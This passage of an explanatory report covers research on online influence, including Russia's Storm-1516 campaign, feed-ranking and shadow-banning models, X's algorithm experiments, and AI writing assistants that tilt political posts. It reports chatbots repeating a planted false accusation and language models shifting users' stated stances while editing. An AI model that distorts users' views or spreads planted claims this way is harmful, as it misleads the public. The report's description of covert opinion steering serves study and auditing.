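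The evidence from 2026 supports DiResta's view that the effect of these campaigns on public opinion remains unproven. It shows more accounts, better English and wider circulation, but none of the investigations described here measured opinion before and after a campaign.

### Storm-1516 and the share of conversation

Storm-1516 is a Russian operation that invents scandals and spreads them online. It has been publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence, according to DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the operation produced fake stories in the first quarter of 2026 at twice the rate of a year earlier.

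Linvill, Patrick Warren and their colleagues at Clemson published a study of the operation in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and his wife, including a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and $1 million of Cartier jewellery. The operators posted each story online, then used influencers to spread it to communities inclined to believe it, where real people repeated it without knowing its origin.

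Linvill and Warren explained their method in an interview with Tech Policy Press, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). Each story contained a word, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", that was hard to avoid when discussing the story but that almost nobody had previously used with Zelenskyy's name. The researchers counted all posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy, and then those that also contained the word. Before a story appeared, almost no posts contained both, so nearly all of the later rise must have come from the story. They didn't need the text of every post, but they read a large sample to check their interpretation of the counts.

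A story accounted on average for about 8 per cent of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared. Linvill says any marketing company would celebrate such a figure.

This is a large share for an invented story, but the effect was probably brief. If each story had disappeared after its week, and people had posted about Zelenskyy at a steady rate, all 11 would have made up only about 1 per cent of the conversation over the year and a half of the study. The average may also be high because of which stories were chosen. Linvill calls them very well documented, and a story that nobody repeats is less likely to become well documented. A story's share can also rise because there are fewer other posts about Zelenskyy that week. For example, 8,000 posts are 8 per cent of 100,000 but only 2 per cent of 400,000.

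The method counts words, so it gives equal weight to posts that spread the Cartier story, debunk it or joke about it. It also counts a hundred posts by one person the same as one post each by a hundred people. The researchers also tracked Google searches for the stories, but someone who searches for "Zelenskyy Bugatti" may be trying to find out whether the story is false. Researchers would have to survey people to learn how many believed a story, and they would need a control group to learn whether it changed people's opinions of Zelenskyy or of aid to Ukraine.

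Linvill says the operation is trying to change the conversation rather than what anybody thinks, and that this can be just as powerful because policymakers may mistake what they see online for public opinion. The operation would then be giving a small, influential audience false evidence about what others think. A politician who wrongly concluded that voters had turned against Zelenskyy might vote against aid even though public opinion had not changed. Linvill and Warren don't claim to have measured belief, and their study does not show that any politician voted against aid for this reason.

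### Planted stories in chatbot answers

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused the Democratic US Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516.

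The next morning, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to users who asked about it, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. The false claim had filled what researchers call a data void, a subject on which no reliable source has yet published anything. It isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or just benefited from them.

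Someone who doubts an anonymous video may ask a chatbot to check it, and will probably treat the reply as independent confirmation even if the chatbot got the claim from the same video. In a model where people need two sources before they adopt a belief, the video and the reply could be enough. How much this mattered depends on how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico that morning, but the published figures cover only views of the video.

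The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested how chatbots handle such gaps by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered. Each model gave 128 answers, and about 90 of them repeated contested or false claims from websites that the Kremlin directs or that share its line. Because the test deliberately looked for subjects without reliable coverage, this rate would not apply to questions about well-reported news.

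## Feed ranking by a platform

A platform changes the influence weights between users when it ranks their feeds, so it can move opinion without adding a post. *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates* (2024) represents a feed with two networks, a fixed one of who follows whom and a second one of the connections that the algorithm's recommendations create.

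Suppose half of a large population starts fully in favour and half fully against, and a neutral feed gives each camp half of everybody's outside attention. The platform then raises the supporters' share to 52 per cent. At equilibrium, average opinion has risen by (1−λ) × 0.02, where λ is people's anchoring to their original opinions. An outside source that took 2 per cent of everyone's attention would often do better:

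| Change | Shift at λ = 0.05 | Shift at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking moves 2% of attention from opponents to supporters | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |
| A source fully in favour takes 2% of attention | 14 points | 2.2 points |

The outside source has more effect because its opinion never changes, while the supporters in the feed are ordinary people who also read their opponents and drift towards the middle. But a platform can redirect far more than 2 per cent of attention. If it gave supporters 70 per cent of it, the average would rise by 14 points even at λ = 0.3.

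### The loop between reader and recommender

Most platforms rank posts to keep people clicking, and what people click on depends on their opinions, which the posts may change. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, model this loop for a user who hears only the recommender:

1. The system shows the user a post with position u.
2. The user responds, for example with a click or more time on the platform. The response is stronger the closer the post is to the user's opinion x. The system records the response but never sees the opinion.
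3. The user's opinion moves to αx₀ + βx + (1−α−β)u, where α is the weight on the original opinion x₀ and β the weight on the current one.
4. The system repeats whichever position has earned the strongest response so far, except that at regular intervals it tries a random one.

If a user starts at 0.3, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, and the system repeatedly shows a post at 0.5, the user's opinion rises to 0.34, then to 0.37, and eventually approaches 0.43. If the system then tries a post at 0.15, the response is weak, because that post is 0.28 away from the user's opinion and the first post is only 0.07 away. The post at 0.15 would have been the better match at the start, so the first post now suits the user better partly because it changed the user's opinion.

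The effect on the whole population depends on the positions from which the system draws its random posts. In one simulation of 5,000 users, these positions centred on one end of the range of opinions, and the population moved towards that end. If the posts have the same spread of positions as the users' original opinions, individuals can change their opinions a lot while the distribution of opinions across the population looks the same.

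In the extreme case, with no anchoring and a system that keeps showing its first random post, each user ends up at the position of that post, wherever they started. If opinions and posts both follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical user moves 21 points (the root-mean-square change), but the final distribution of opinions is identical to the initial one. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, the typical move is 14 points and the standard deviation narrows to 11, which a good poll could detect. In Lanzetti and colleagues' simulations, the difference between individual and population changes shrinks as anchoring grows.

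Because these shifts in opinion cancel out, a pollster who interviews a new sample each month would miss them, but could find them by returning to the same people. For the same reason, they are of little use to a campaign. To shift the average, a platform would have to favour one side in the posts it tried.

Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, add influence between users. Their recommender shows the same item to everyone in a pool of users, and engagement at any moment is highest when the item matches the pool's average opinion. They prove that always showing such an item is equivalent to anchored averaging with different weights, where the weight each user gives the recommender is split equally among everyone in the pool.

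A recommender that always showed one extreme would instead act as a stubborn source. Sprenger and colleagues derive limits on how far it could push each person in a network of any shape. In a uniform population that starts at 0.5, with λ = 0.3 and a fifth of outside attention going to the recommender, the average opinion could end up between 0.34 and 0.66.

Showing everyone an extreme position can fail to move them to it, as in the bounded-confidence models. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) models a recommendation's influence as falling smoothly with its distance from the reader's opinion. One of its worked cases implies that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a population starting at 0.5 moves to 0.7 if the feed shows everyone posts at 0.7, but stops at about 0.53 if the posts are at 0.95. The exact stopping point is partly an artefact, because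 in this model a rejected post draws the reader towards the middle of the scale. The paper also shows that a feed can bring everyone to the target opinion if it keeps each reader's recommendations close enough to that reader's current opinion to be persuasive.

### Hiding the right posts

Shadow banning means limiting who sees a user's posts without telling the user. In *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning*, Chen and Zaman (2024) worked out how a platform could use it to steer opinion. For each link from an author to a follower, the platform chooses what fraction of the author's posts to hide from that follower. Its goal is to raise the average opinion, bring opinions closer together or drive them apart.

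Planning a whole year of such choices for millions of links is impractical, so each day the platform chooses the policy that moves opinion towards the goal fastest at that moment. Every link contributes separately to that speed, which makes the problem a linear program, and computers can solve these quickly even when they are very large. To raise average opinion, the platform in effect ranks the links by how strongly each pulls its reader's opinion down, then blocks those with the strongest downward pull until it reaches its limit.

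The simulations covered a year on two Twitter networks of 30,000 users each, with half the users on each side of the opinion midpoint. One network came from discussion of the 2016 US presidential election and had 844,563 follower links. The other came from discussion of the French Gilets Jaunes protests and had 1,084,678. The platform could hide at most 5 per cent of posts on average across all links, but could block individual links completely. Readers ignored posts more than 0.1 from their own opinion, and any other post moved their opinion 0.3 per cent of the way towards the one it expressed.

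| Goal | US election | Gilets Jaunes |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the average opinion | 9% higher | 12% higher |
| Reduce the variance | 7% lower | 23% lower |
| Increase the variance | 40% higher | 60% higher |

The rise of 9 to 12 per cent is relative to a simulated year without shadow banning, and amounts to about 0.05 for an average opinion near 0.5. Raising the overall limit on shadow banning above 10 per cent brought no further gain, because a small number of links mattered most. Opinion hardly changed when the platform could hide no more than half the posts on any one link, because those few links needed more hidden than that.

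A policy of this kind can be hard to recognise because it may hide more posts from the side it is meant to help. To move the US network towards Trump, the platform hid posts from Republicans slightly more often than posts from Democrats, counting anyone with an opinion above 0.5 as a Republican. In the French network, it shadow banned supporters of the protests at nearly three times the rate of opponents while trying to increase support.

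This is because the policy blocks any post that would lower its reader's opinion, whichever side the author is on. A supporter at 0.75 lowers the opinion of a follower at 0.8 but raises that of a follower at 0.7, so the platform hides the post from the first and shows it to the second. Because readers respond only to nearby opinions, many of the links that lower opinions run between people on the same side. The count also treats an author as shadow banned if even one follower misses some posts, so it is a poor measure of how much of the audience the author loses.

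Chen and Zaman conclude that an auditor should examine links between users rather than individual users, and check whether the hidden posts would mostly have moved readers' opinions in one direction. This audit requires the platform's records of who saw what and an estimate of every user's opinion.

In this model, people move only towards opinions they see, so a platform that hides posts cannot push anybody beyond the most extreme opinion already in the network. Running accounts does not have this limit. The model also probably overstates the shifts, because nobody in it is anchored to an original opinion and the platform knows every user's position exactly. Still, the policy moved opinions in the intended direction for every combination of tolerance and persuasiveness tested.

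### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best field evidence on a platform's own ranking comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, independently of X. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

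Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one in which some chronological users switched to the algorithmic feed and another in which some algorithmic users switched to the chronological feed. In both, the remaining users kept their original feed.

Switching it on moved opinion in a conservative direction. An index of all the questions on policy and current news rose by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If answers follow a bell curve, that takes someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. On individual questions, compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed:

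- The share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable was 25.2 per cent instead of 19.6.
- People were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration, crime and inflation.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelenskyy.

Party identification did not change, nor did the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one. Views shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and changed little among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

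Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. The index differed by only 0.017 standard deviations between people who left the algorithmic feed and people who kept it. About 3,750 people took part in this half of the experiment, compared with about 1,200 in the other, so a small sample can't explain the result.

To learn what the algorithm promoted, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed.

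| Share of posts | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Conservative posts increased modestly, and liberal posts still outnumbered them in both feeds. The mix of accounts posting about politics changed more, with activists taking up more of the feed and news outlets much less.

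### What stays in the follow list

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off to the accounts that people follow. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow. Some users like these posts and follow the accounts, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed as well. In a model, the ranking would first change the influence weights directly, and users would then make part of the change permanent by following new accounts.

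The researchers checked this with the follow lists of 2,387 participants. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those assigned to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of the rest. The increase in followed activists was entirely in conservative activists. The team also compared what the two groups' chronological feeds would contain after the seven weeks. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60 per cent) higher for people who had spent those weeks with the algorithm on.

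People who switched off the algorithmic feed kept following the same kinds of accounts. Most had presumably chosen whom to follow while the algorithm was suggesting accounts to them, so the chronological feed still showed them posts from many of the accounts it had suggested.

This explanation fits the data well, but the experiment doesn't fully test it, because no user had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Users who started on the chronological feed were also older, more often had a degree and used X more for news than those who started on the algorithmic feed. Adjusting for these traits left the results unchanged, but people who deliberately choose a chronological feed may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as wanting to control what they see.

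Opinions could also persist independently of the follow list. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare such experiments to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. These users would barely lose any fluency, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing.

### Facebook, Instagram and a reranked X

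Earlier experiments with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had suggested that feed ranking has little effect on political opinion. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users of both platforms to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. The researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

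Two related experiments from the same collaboration removed reshared posts from people's feeds or reduced content from politically like-minded sources. Neither changed political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

All three experiments took something away from people who already used the algorithm, so they resemble the half of the X experiment that also found no effect. None of them shows what happens when someone starts using Facebook's algorithm. The Facebook and X results are therefore compatible, but they don't prove that Facebook's ranking had an earlier effect. Its algorithm may not have favoured one side in a way that changed minds.

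A third team did find an effect from taking posts away. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked the feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 without the company's help. *Science* published the work in 2025. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed and sent it to a language model, which scored political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

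Participants saw their normal feed for three days, and then the treatment ran for a week. For one group, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91 per cent compared with a control group. For another, it added hostile posts that fitted their own politics, which raised their exposure by 23 per cent.

The day after the treatment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Reduced exposure made them 2.1 degrees warmer and increased exposure 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-run rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that come within 0.2 degrees of zero. Anger and sadness changed while participants were scrolling, but there was no detectable difference in the final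 survey.

These findings can be reconciled with those of Gauthier and colleagues, who found no change in feelings between the parties after seven weeks. X's algorithm changed many things about the feed at once, whereas the extension targeted the posts most likely to create hostility. The extension also demoted hostile posts from accounts that people followed, which a switch to the chronological feed leaves in place. That difference may explain why removing content had an effect in one experiment and not in the others.

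The choice of questions also matters. Party identification is among the most stable political attitudes, and seven weeks is a short time to change it. The investigations into Trump were current news in 2023, and people may have had less settled views on them. A campaign that wanted to influence one pending decision could benefit from a shift in such views even if nobody changed party.

### What an experiment on individuals misses

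All of these experiments compared people whose feeds had changed with people whose feeds had not. If a platform changes everybody's feed, each user also hears from others whose opinions have moved. Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Facebook experiment on voting in the United States. Showing users that their friends had voted produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the users' friends, so a study of the direct effect alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

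In the two-camp example, the average rises by 1.4 points when the platform gives supporters 52 per cent of everybody's attention and λ is 0.3. If the platform changes only one person's feed, that person moves by 0.42 points, because everyone they listen to stays where they were. In this model, an experiment on one person's feed therefore measures only a fraction λ of the full effect, which is a twentieth for a weakly anchored population (λ = 0.05).

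Real spillovers could be smaller than this, or work in the opposite direction, for instance if a visible gain for one side provokes the other to post more. Spillovers can also make the comparison less reliable, since a participant with an altered feed may influence someone in the control group. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore object to researchers' claims that the Meta experiments "rule out" moderate or large effects on society. They recommend experiments on whole clusters of connected users, alongside simulations and observational studies.

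Ranking also affects what people post. Kevin Munger, who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, argues that social media has its largest effect on the people who produce posts, because they adapt to whatever earns a reaction. If X promotes activists over newspapers, more people may start writing like activists. A platform-wide change in ranking could reveal this effect, but an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers can't, because it gives authors almost no reason to write differently.

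### Effect and intent

X's algorithm had a conservative effect in 2023, a year before the platform's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. The experiment measured the effects of the ranking but not the motives of its designers, so it does not establish a link between the two. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under the previous owners.

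A feed algorithm can favour one political side without anyone intending it. If one side's posts attract more reactions, a system that ranks by reactions will show more of them. Posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The same algorithm could favour the other side in another year or country if that side's posts attracted more reactions there.

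A feed's apparent neutrality does not show that the platform has no political goal. Chen and Zaman simulated a platform that pursued one while appearing neutral, or even biased against the side it was helping. Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the company, such as instructions to engineers or records of which ranking changes managers tested and why they kept them.

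## AI that edits or explains people's posts

AI that polishes or explains posts changes what readers take them to mean, unlike a ranking algorithm, which doesn't alter their wording. If the AI is biased on a subject, it can introduce that bias into millions of conversations at once.

### Nine models and thirteen topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues looked for such leanings in nine language models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. They gave the models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked them either to turn an argument into a social media post or to improve an existing tweet, while keeping the user's voice and meaning.

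Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with human-written texts from both sides. The tilt is the average change in score across supporters' and opponents' posts. Stating everyone's view more forcefully would raise supporters' scores and lower opponents', so the changes would largely cancel out in the average.

Google's Gemma 3 12B moved tweets towards support for feminism, abortion, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and away from support for atheism. The other models mostly leaned the same way, so the measured tilts did not cancel out, though a few models showed no detectable tilt on some topics.

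These averages leave out any rewrite that ended up on the other side of 0.5, because few people would post the reverse of what they think. Such reversals were common on some topics, and they mostly ran in one direction:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
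| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

Some reversals came from missed sarcasm. One tweet mocked the United Nations for worrying about cracking ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The Ministral model rewrote it as a sincere expression of alarm.

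A model's stated opinion poorly predicts how it tilts posts. The correlation between the two was only 0.41, and the models gave favorable opinions of atheism but tilted posts against it.

The study's weak point is its scoring. The software classified 87 to 90 per cent of the human-written texts correctly, but an upbeat AI style might resemble supporters' posts more than opponents', which would raise the score without changing what a human reader would conclude. When the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, the tilts moved as expected, and the one in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed. This shows that the scores respond to real changes in slant, but it does not rule out a constant error. It also shows that a company can change the direction of a tilt with one sentence of instructions.

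### An unseen neighbour

To find out what a small tilt does to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues add it to anchored averaging. People still keep a weight λ on their original opinion, but they now hear an altered version of everyone else's. An opinion x reaches others as

f(x) = mx + (1−m)ν

where ν is the position that the AI leaves unchanged, and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the author's opinion survives. With m = 0.9 and ν = 1, an opinion of 0.5 reads as 0.55 and flat opposition reads as 0.1.

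Each person hears a mixture of their contacts' real opinions, with weight m, and the constant ν, with weight 1−m. The equations are the same as those for a stubborn source that always holds the view ν, with source attention ε = 1−m. An AI that moves every post a tenth of the way towards ν therefore has the same effect, without anyone having to follow it, as a stubborn source that gets a tenth of everyone's outside attention.

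The one-off tilt is the amount by which the AI would change the average if it edited everybody's original opinion once. The final shift in average opinion is the one-off tilt multiplied by

(1−λ) / (λ + (1−λ)(1−m))

This amplification factor holds when everyone has the same λ, everyone receives as much attention as they give, and the AI edits every message. Suppose opinion averages 0.5, with ν = 1, m = 0.9 and λ = 0.3. The one-off tilt is 0.05 and the factor is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, so the average ends up about 0.095 higher.

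The first round of posts raises the average by only 0.035, because people keep 30 per cent of their weight on their original opinions. People then write slightly more favourable posts, which the AI edits again. Each round adds 63 per cent of what the previous one added (0.022, then 0.014, and so on), so the total rise approaches 0.095.

| Anchoring λ | Amplification of a 0.05 tilt | Final shift |
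|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.021 |

The network amplifies the tilt only if m(1−λ) is greater than λ. When m = 0.9, the anchoring λ must be below about 0.47. If the population is more strongly anchored, the final shift is smaller than the one-off tilt.

### Simulations on a Twitter network

Real edits are nonlinear, so the researchers fitted curves to Gemma's edits and used them in simulations on a Twitter network of 81,306 users with about 1.8 million follower links. The AI edited every post by a fixed share of users, called adopters, and no other posts. Users' original opinions clustered around 0.25 and 0.75, and anchoring varied slightly from person to person.

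In the abortion simulations, 40 per cent of users began on the supportive side and λ averaged 0.3. Average opinion stayed on the opposing side without AI, and became more supportive as the share of adopters grew. When 60 per cent of users were adopters, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off tilt across a range of starting opinions and levels of anchoring. Shifts were largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

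The 8.9 figure is a maximum and probably depends on weak anchoring. In the straight-line model, amplification cannot exceed (1−λ)/λ. That limit is 2.3 at λ = 0.3, and amplification can reach 8.9 only if λ is about 0.1 or less. The limit may not hold exactly for the fitted curves, but their shifts also grew as anchoring weakened.

Both adoption and anchoring may change as opinions do. In a variant of the simulation, people used the AI less as their views became more extreme, and average opinion moved further in the AI's direction. When people also became less anchored as their contacts' posts diverged from their original views, average opinion moved less. The simple formula would imply the opposite in both cases, so it is unreliable when people's habits respond to their opinions.

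### One line in Grok's instructions

X's "Explain this post" feature uses the company's Grok model to give readers background on a post. X has published the instructions it gives the model, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature. They chose 78 tweets about abortion from 2016 that were still online, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life, each from a different account. Grok explained each tweet five times, using three bullet points each time, which produced 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each claim supported abortion, opposed it or did neither.

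In Grok's explanations of pro-choice tweets, 35 per cent of the claims supported the tweet's stance and 10 per cent opposed it. Most of the claims in its explanations of pro-life tweets supported the tweet's stance, and 4 per cent opposed it. After adjusting for repeated explanations of the same tweets, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life authors 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones (95 per cent interval 9 to 38).

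X's instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. The researchers repeated the test with each guideline removed in turn. One guideline asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for unafraid of disapproval). This guideline accounted for 20 of the 24 points, and without it there was no statistically detectable bias.

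The tweets were the same with and without the guideline, so even if the pro-life tweets contained more claims that Grok could back up, that cannot explain why the gap shrank. But the guideline does not mention abortion, and the audit provides no evidence that anybody at X wanted this result. The audit covered only one subject, used ten-year-old tweets, and did not measure whether the explanations changed readers' minds.

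### What happens to the writer

In the model, an AI edit affects only the people who read the post. Experiments suggest that writing with an AI assistant that favors one side can also change the author's opinion.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions either favourable to social media or critical of it. In any given sentence, people with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

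In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The assistants changed the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations and the writers' stated attitudes by about 0.2, so someone who judged public opinion from the posts would have overestimated the change in what people thought. The researchers chose a strong slant and a topic on which few people have entrenched views, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an everyday effect.

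Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and fracking. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that attitudes to testing moved towards the assistant's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes shifted less when people read the same arguments as a list before writing. The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks in advance and again found a shift towards the assistant's side. Neither experiment tested whether the change lasted.

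About 30 per cent of participants in the testing experiment accepted no suggestions, but their attitudes also shifted. They had still read the suggestions and decided what to do with them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) finds that people writing with AI suggestions shift from drawing ideas from memory to judging and elaborating on the AI's ideas. A writer who rejects every suggested sentence may still write about the subjects those sentences raised.

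### Whether anything undoes the tilt

The predicted shift in public opinion would be smaller if users corrected the AI's edits, if readers discounted them, or if different AI systems leaned in opposite directions. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on all three. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. An AI model then produced a version from the writer's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, and the writer was asked to edit it until it reflected their own opinion.

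Writers changed the AI's text only 23 per cent of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63 per cent of the time. If people publish the AI version 63 per cent of the time in the worked example above, the final shift falls from 0.095 to about 0.064. The shift would be even smaller if people mostly accepted edits they already agreed with, as Jakesch and colleagues' participants tended to do, because an edit towards ν barely changes the post of someone already near ν. People may also check the AI's text more carefully when a post carries their name and their employer might read it.

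Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme did not change how often they edited or which version they chose. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some participants about their assistant's bias, but those participants' attitudes shifted just as much. This is perhaps less surprising given that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

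Readers did not discount the AI's text either, but nobody had told them that AI was involved. They trusted the AI's users more in a game played for small sums of money. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed this little. In the model, this would give edited posts extra influence weight. Readers who knew about the editing might respond differently, but to correct for it properly they would need to know the direction and size of the AI's bias.

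The effects of different AI systems are also unlikely to cancel out by chance. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all changed how readers saw the writers, and no two of them had detectable effects in opposite directions on any measure. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar agreement between model families and suggest overlapping training data as a reason. Deliberate choices could still make the effects cancel, since Grok's slant depended on its instructions. If half of all posts passed through an AI with ν = 1 and half through an equally strong one with ν = 0, together they would act like a single neighbour at 0.5.

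The tilts of a single model can also cancel out. Gemma made tweets more favourable to both Clinton and Trump, which would matter little in a race between them. Readers in the study by Röttger and colleagues found AI-assisted writers friendlier and more optimistic, so part of the measured tilt may be a general tendency to make posts more approving. That tendency cannot explain all of the tilt, because the models turned support for the death penalty into opposition far more often than the reverse.

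Röttger and colleagues' main political finding was that readers judged AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. This fits the straight-line model badly, because that model pulls everyone towards one position ν. If the AI instead increased every opinion's distance from 0.5 by a tenth, an evenly balanced population would keep its average. A population with a starting average of 0.6 and λ = 0.3 would settle at an average of 0.63, as long as no individual opinion reached the end of the scale. With λ = 0.05, the average would keep rising until the end of the scale stopped it. An AI with no preferred side could therefore strengthen an existing majority.

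Developers can reduce this exaggeration, but users may like the results less. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance had no reliable effect. Generating several versions and choosing the one predicted to distort the stance least cut the exaggeration by 55 per cent. But this also made the writing seem less confident and less clear, and writers preferred the AI's version in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent.

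### What EU law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that tilting people's posts in this way is legal in the European Union. They describe the EU's AI Act as not yet in force, but it entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its transparency rules, in Article 50, apply from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). Their conclusion still holds because, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, Article 50 does not restrict what AI can be used for.

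The article requires companies that offer generative AI to put a machine-readable mark on its output. It exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the meaning. A rewrite that turned opposition into support would presumably need a mark. A company could argue that a shift from 0.50 to 0.55 needs no mark, but the model amplifies small shifts like this. Readers learn of a mark only if they run a detection tool.

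Organisations and professionals who use AI to publish text on matters of public interest must visibly label some of it. The duty does not cover people posting in a personal capacity, or platforms that only pass on what others have written. It also does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, a chatbot's news summary counts as unpublished if only the user who asked for it can see it, so an explanation from Grok that appears only to the reader who requested it would seem to fall outside the duty too.

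The EU has postponed its stricter rules for AI systems intended to influence elections or voting until 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that these rules would apply to a tool for improving posts, because it has no such declared purpose. They also find it unclear whether developers' existing duties to test and document their models cover slant in edited text.

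The Digital Services Act, a separate law that already binds platforms, may apply more broadly. It requires platforms with 45 million or more monthly users to assess and reduce risks to elections and civic debate, and to give approved researchers access to data for studying those risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues think a court would want evidence that the edits harm elections or civic debate, which nobody has yet collected on a real platform. They also doubt that the EU will enforce its rules effectively against large technology companies.

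## Chatbots that talk to people one at a time

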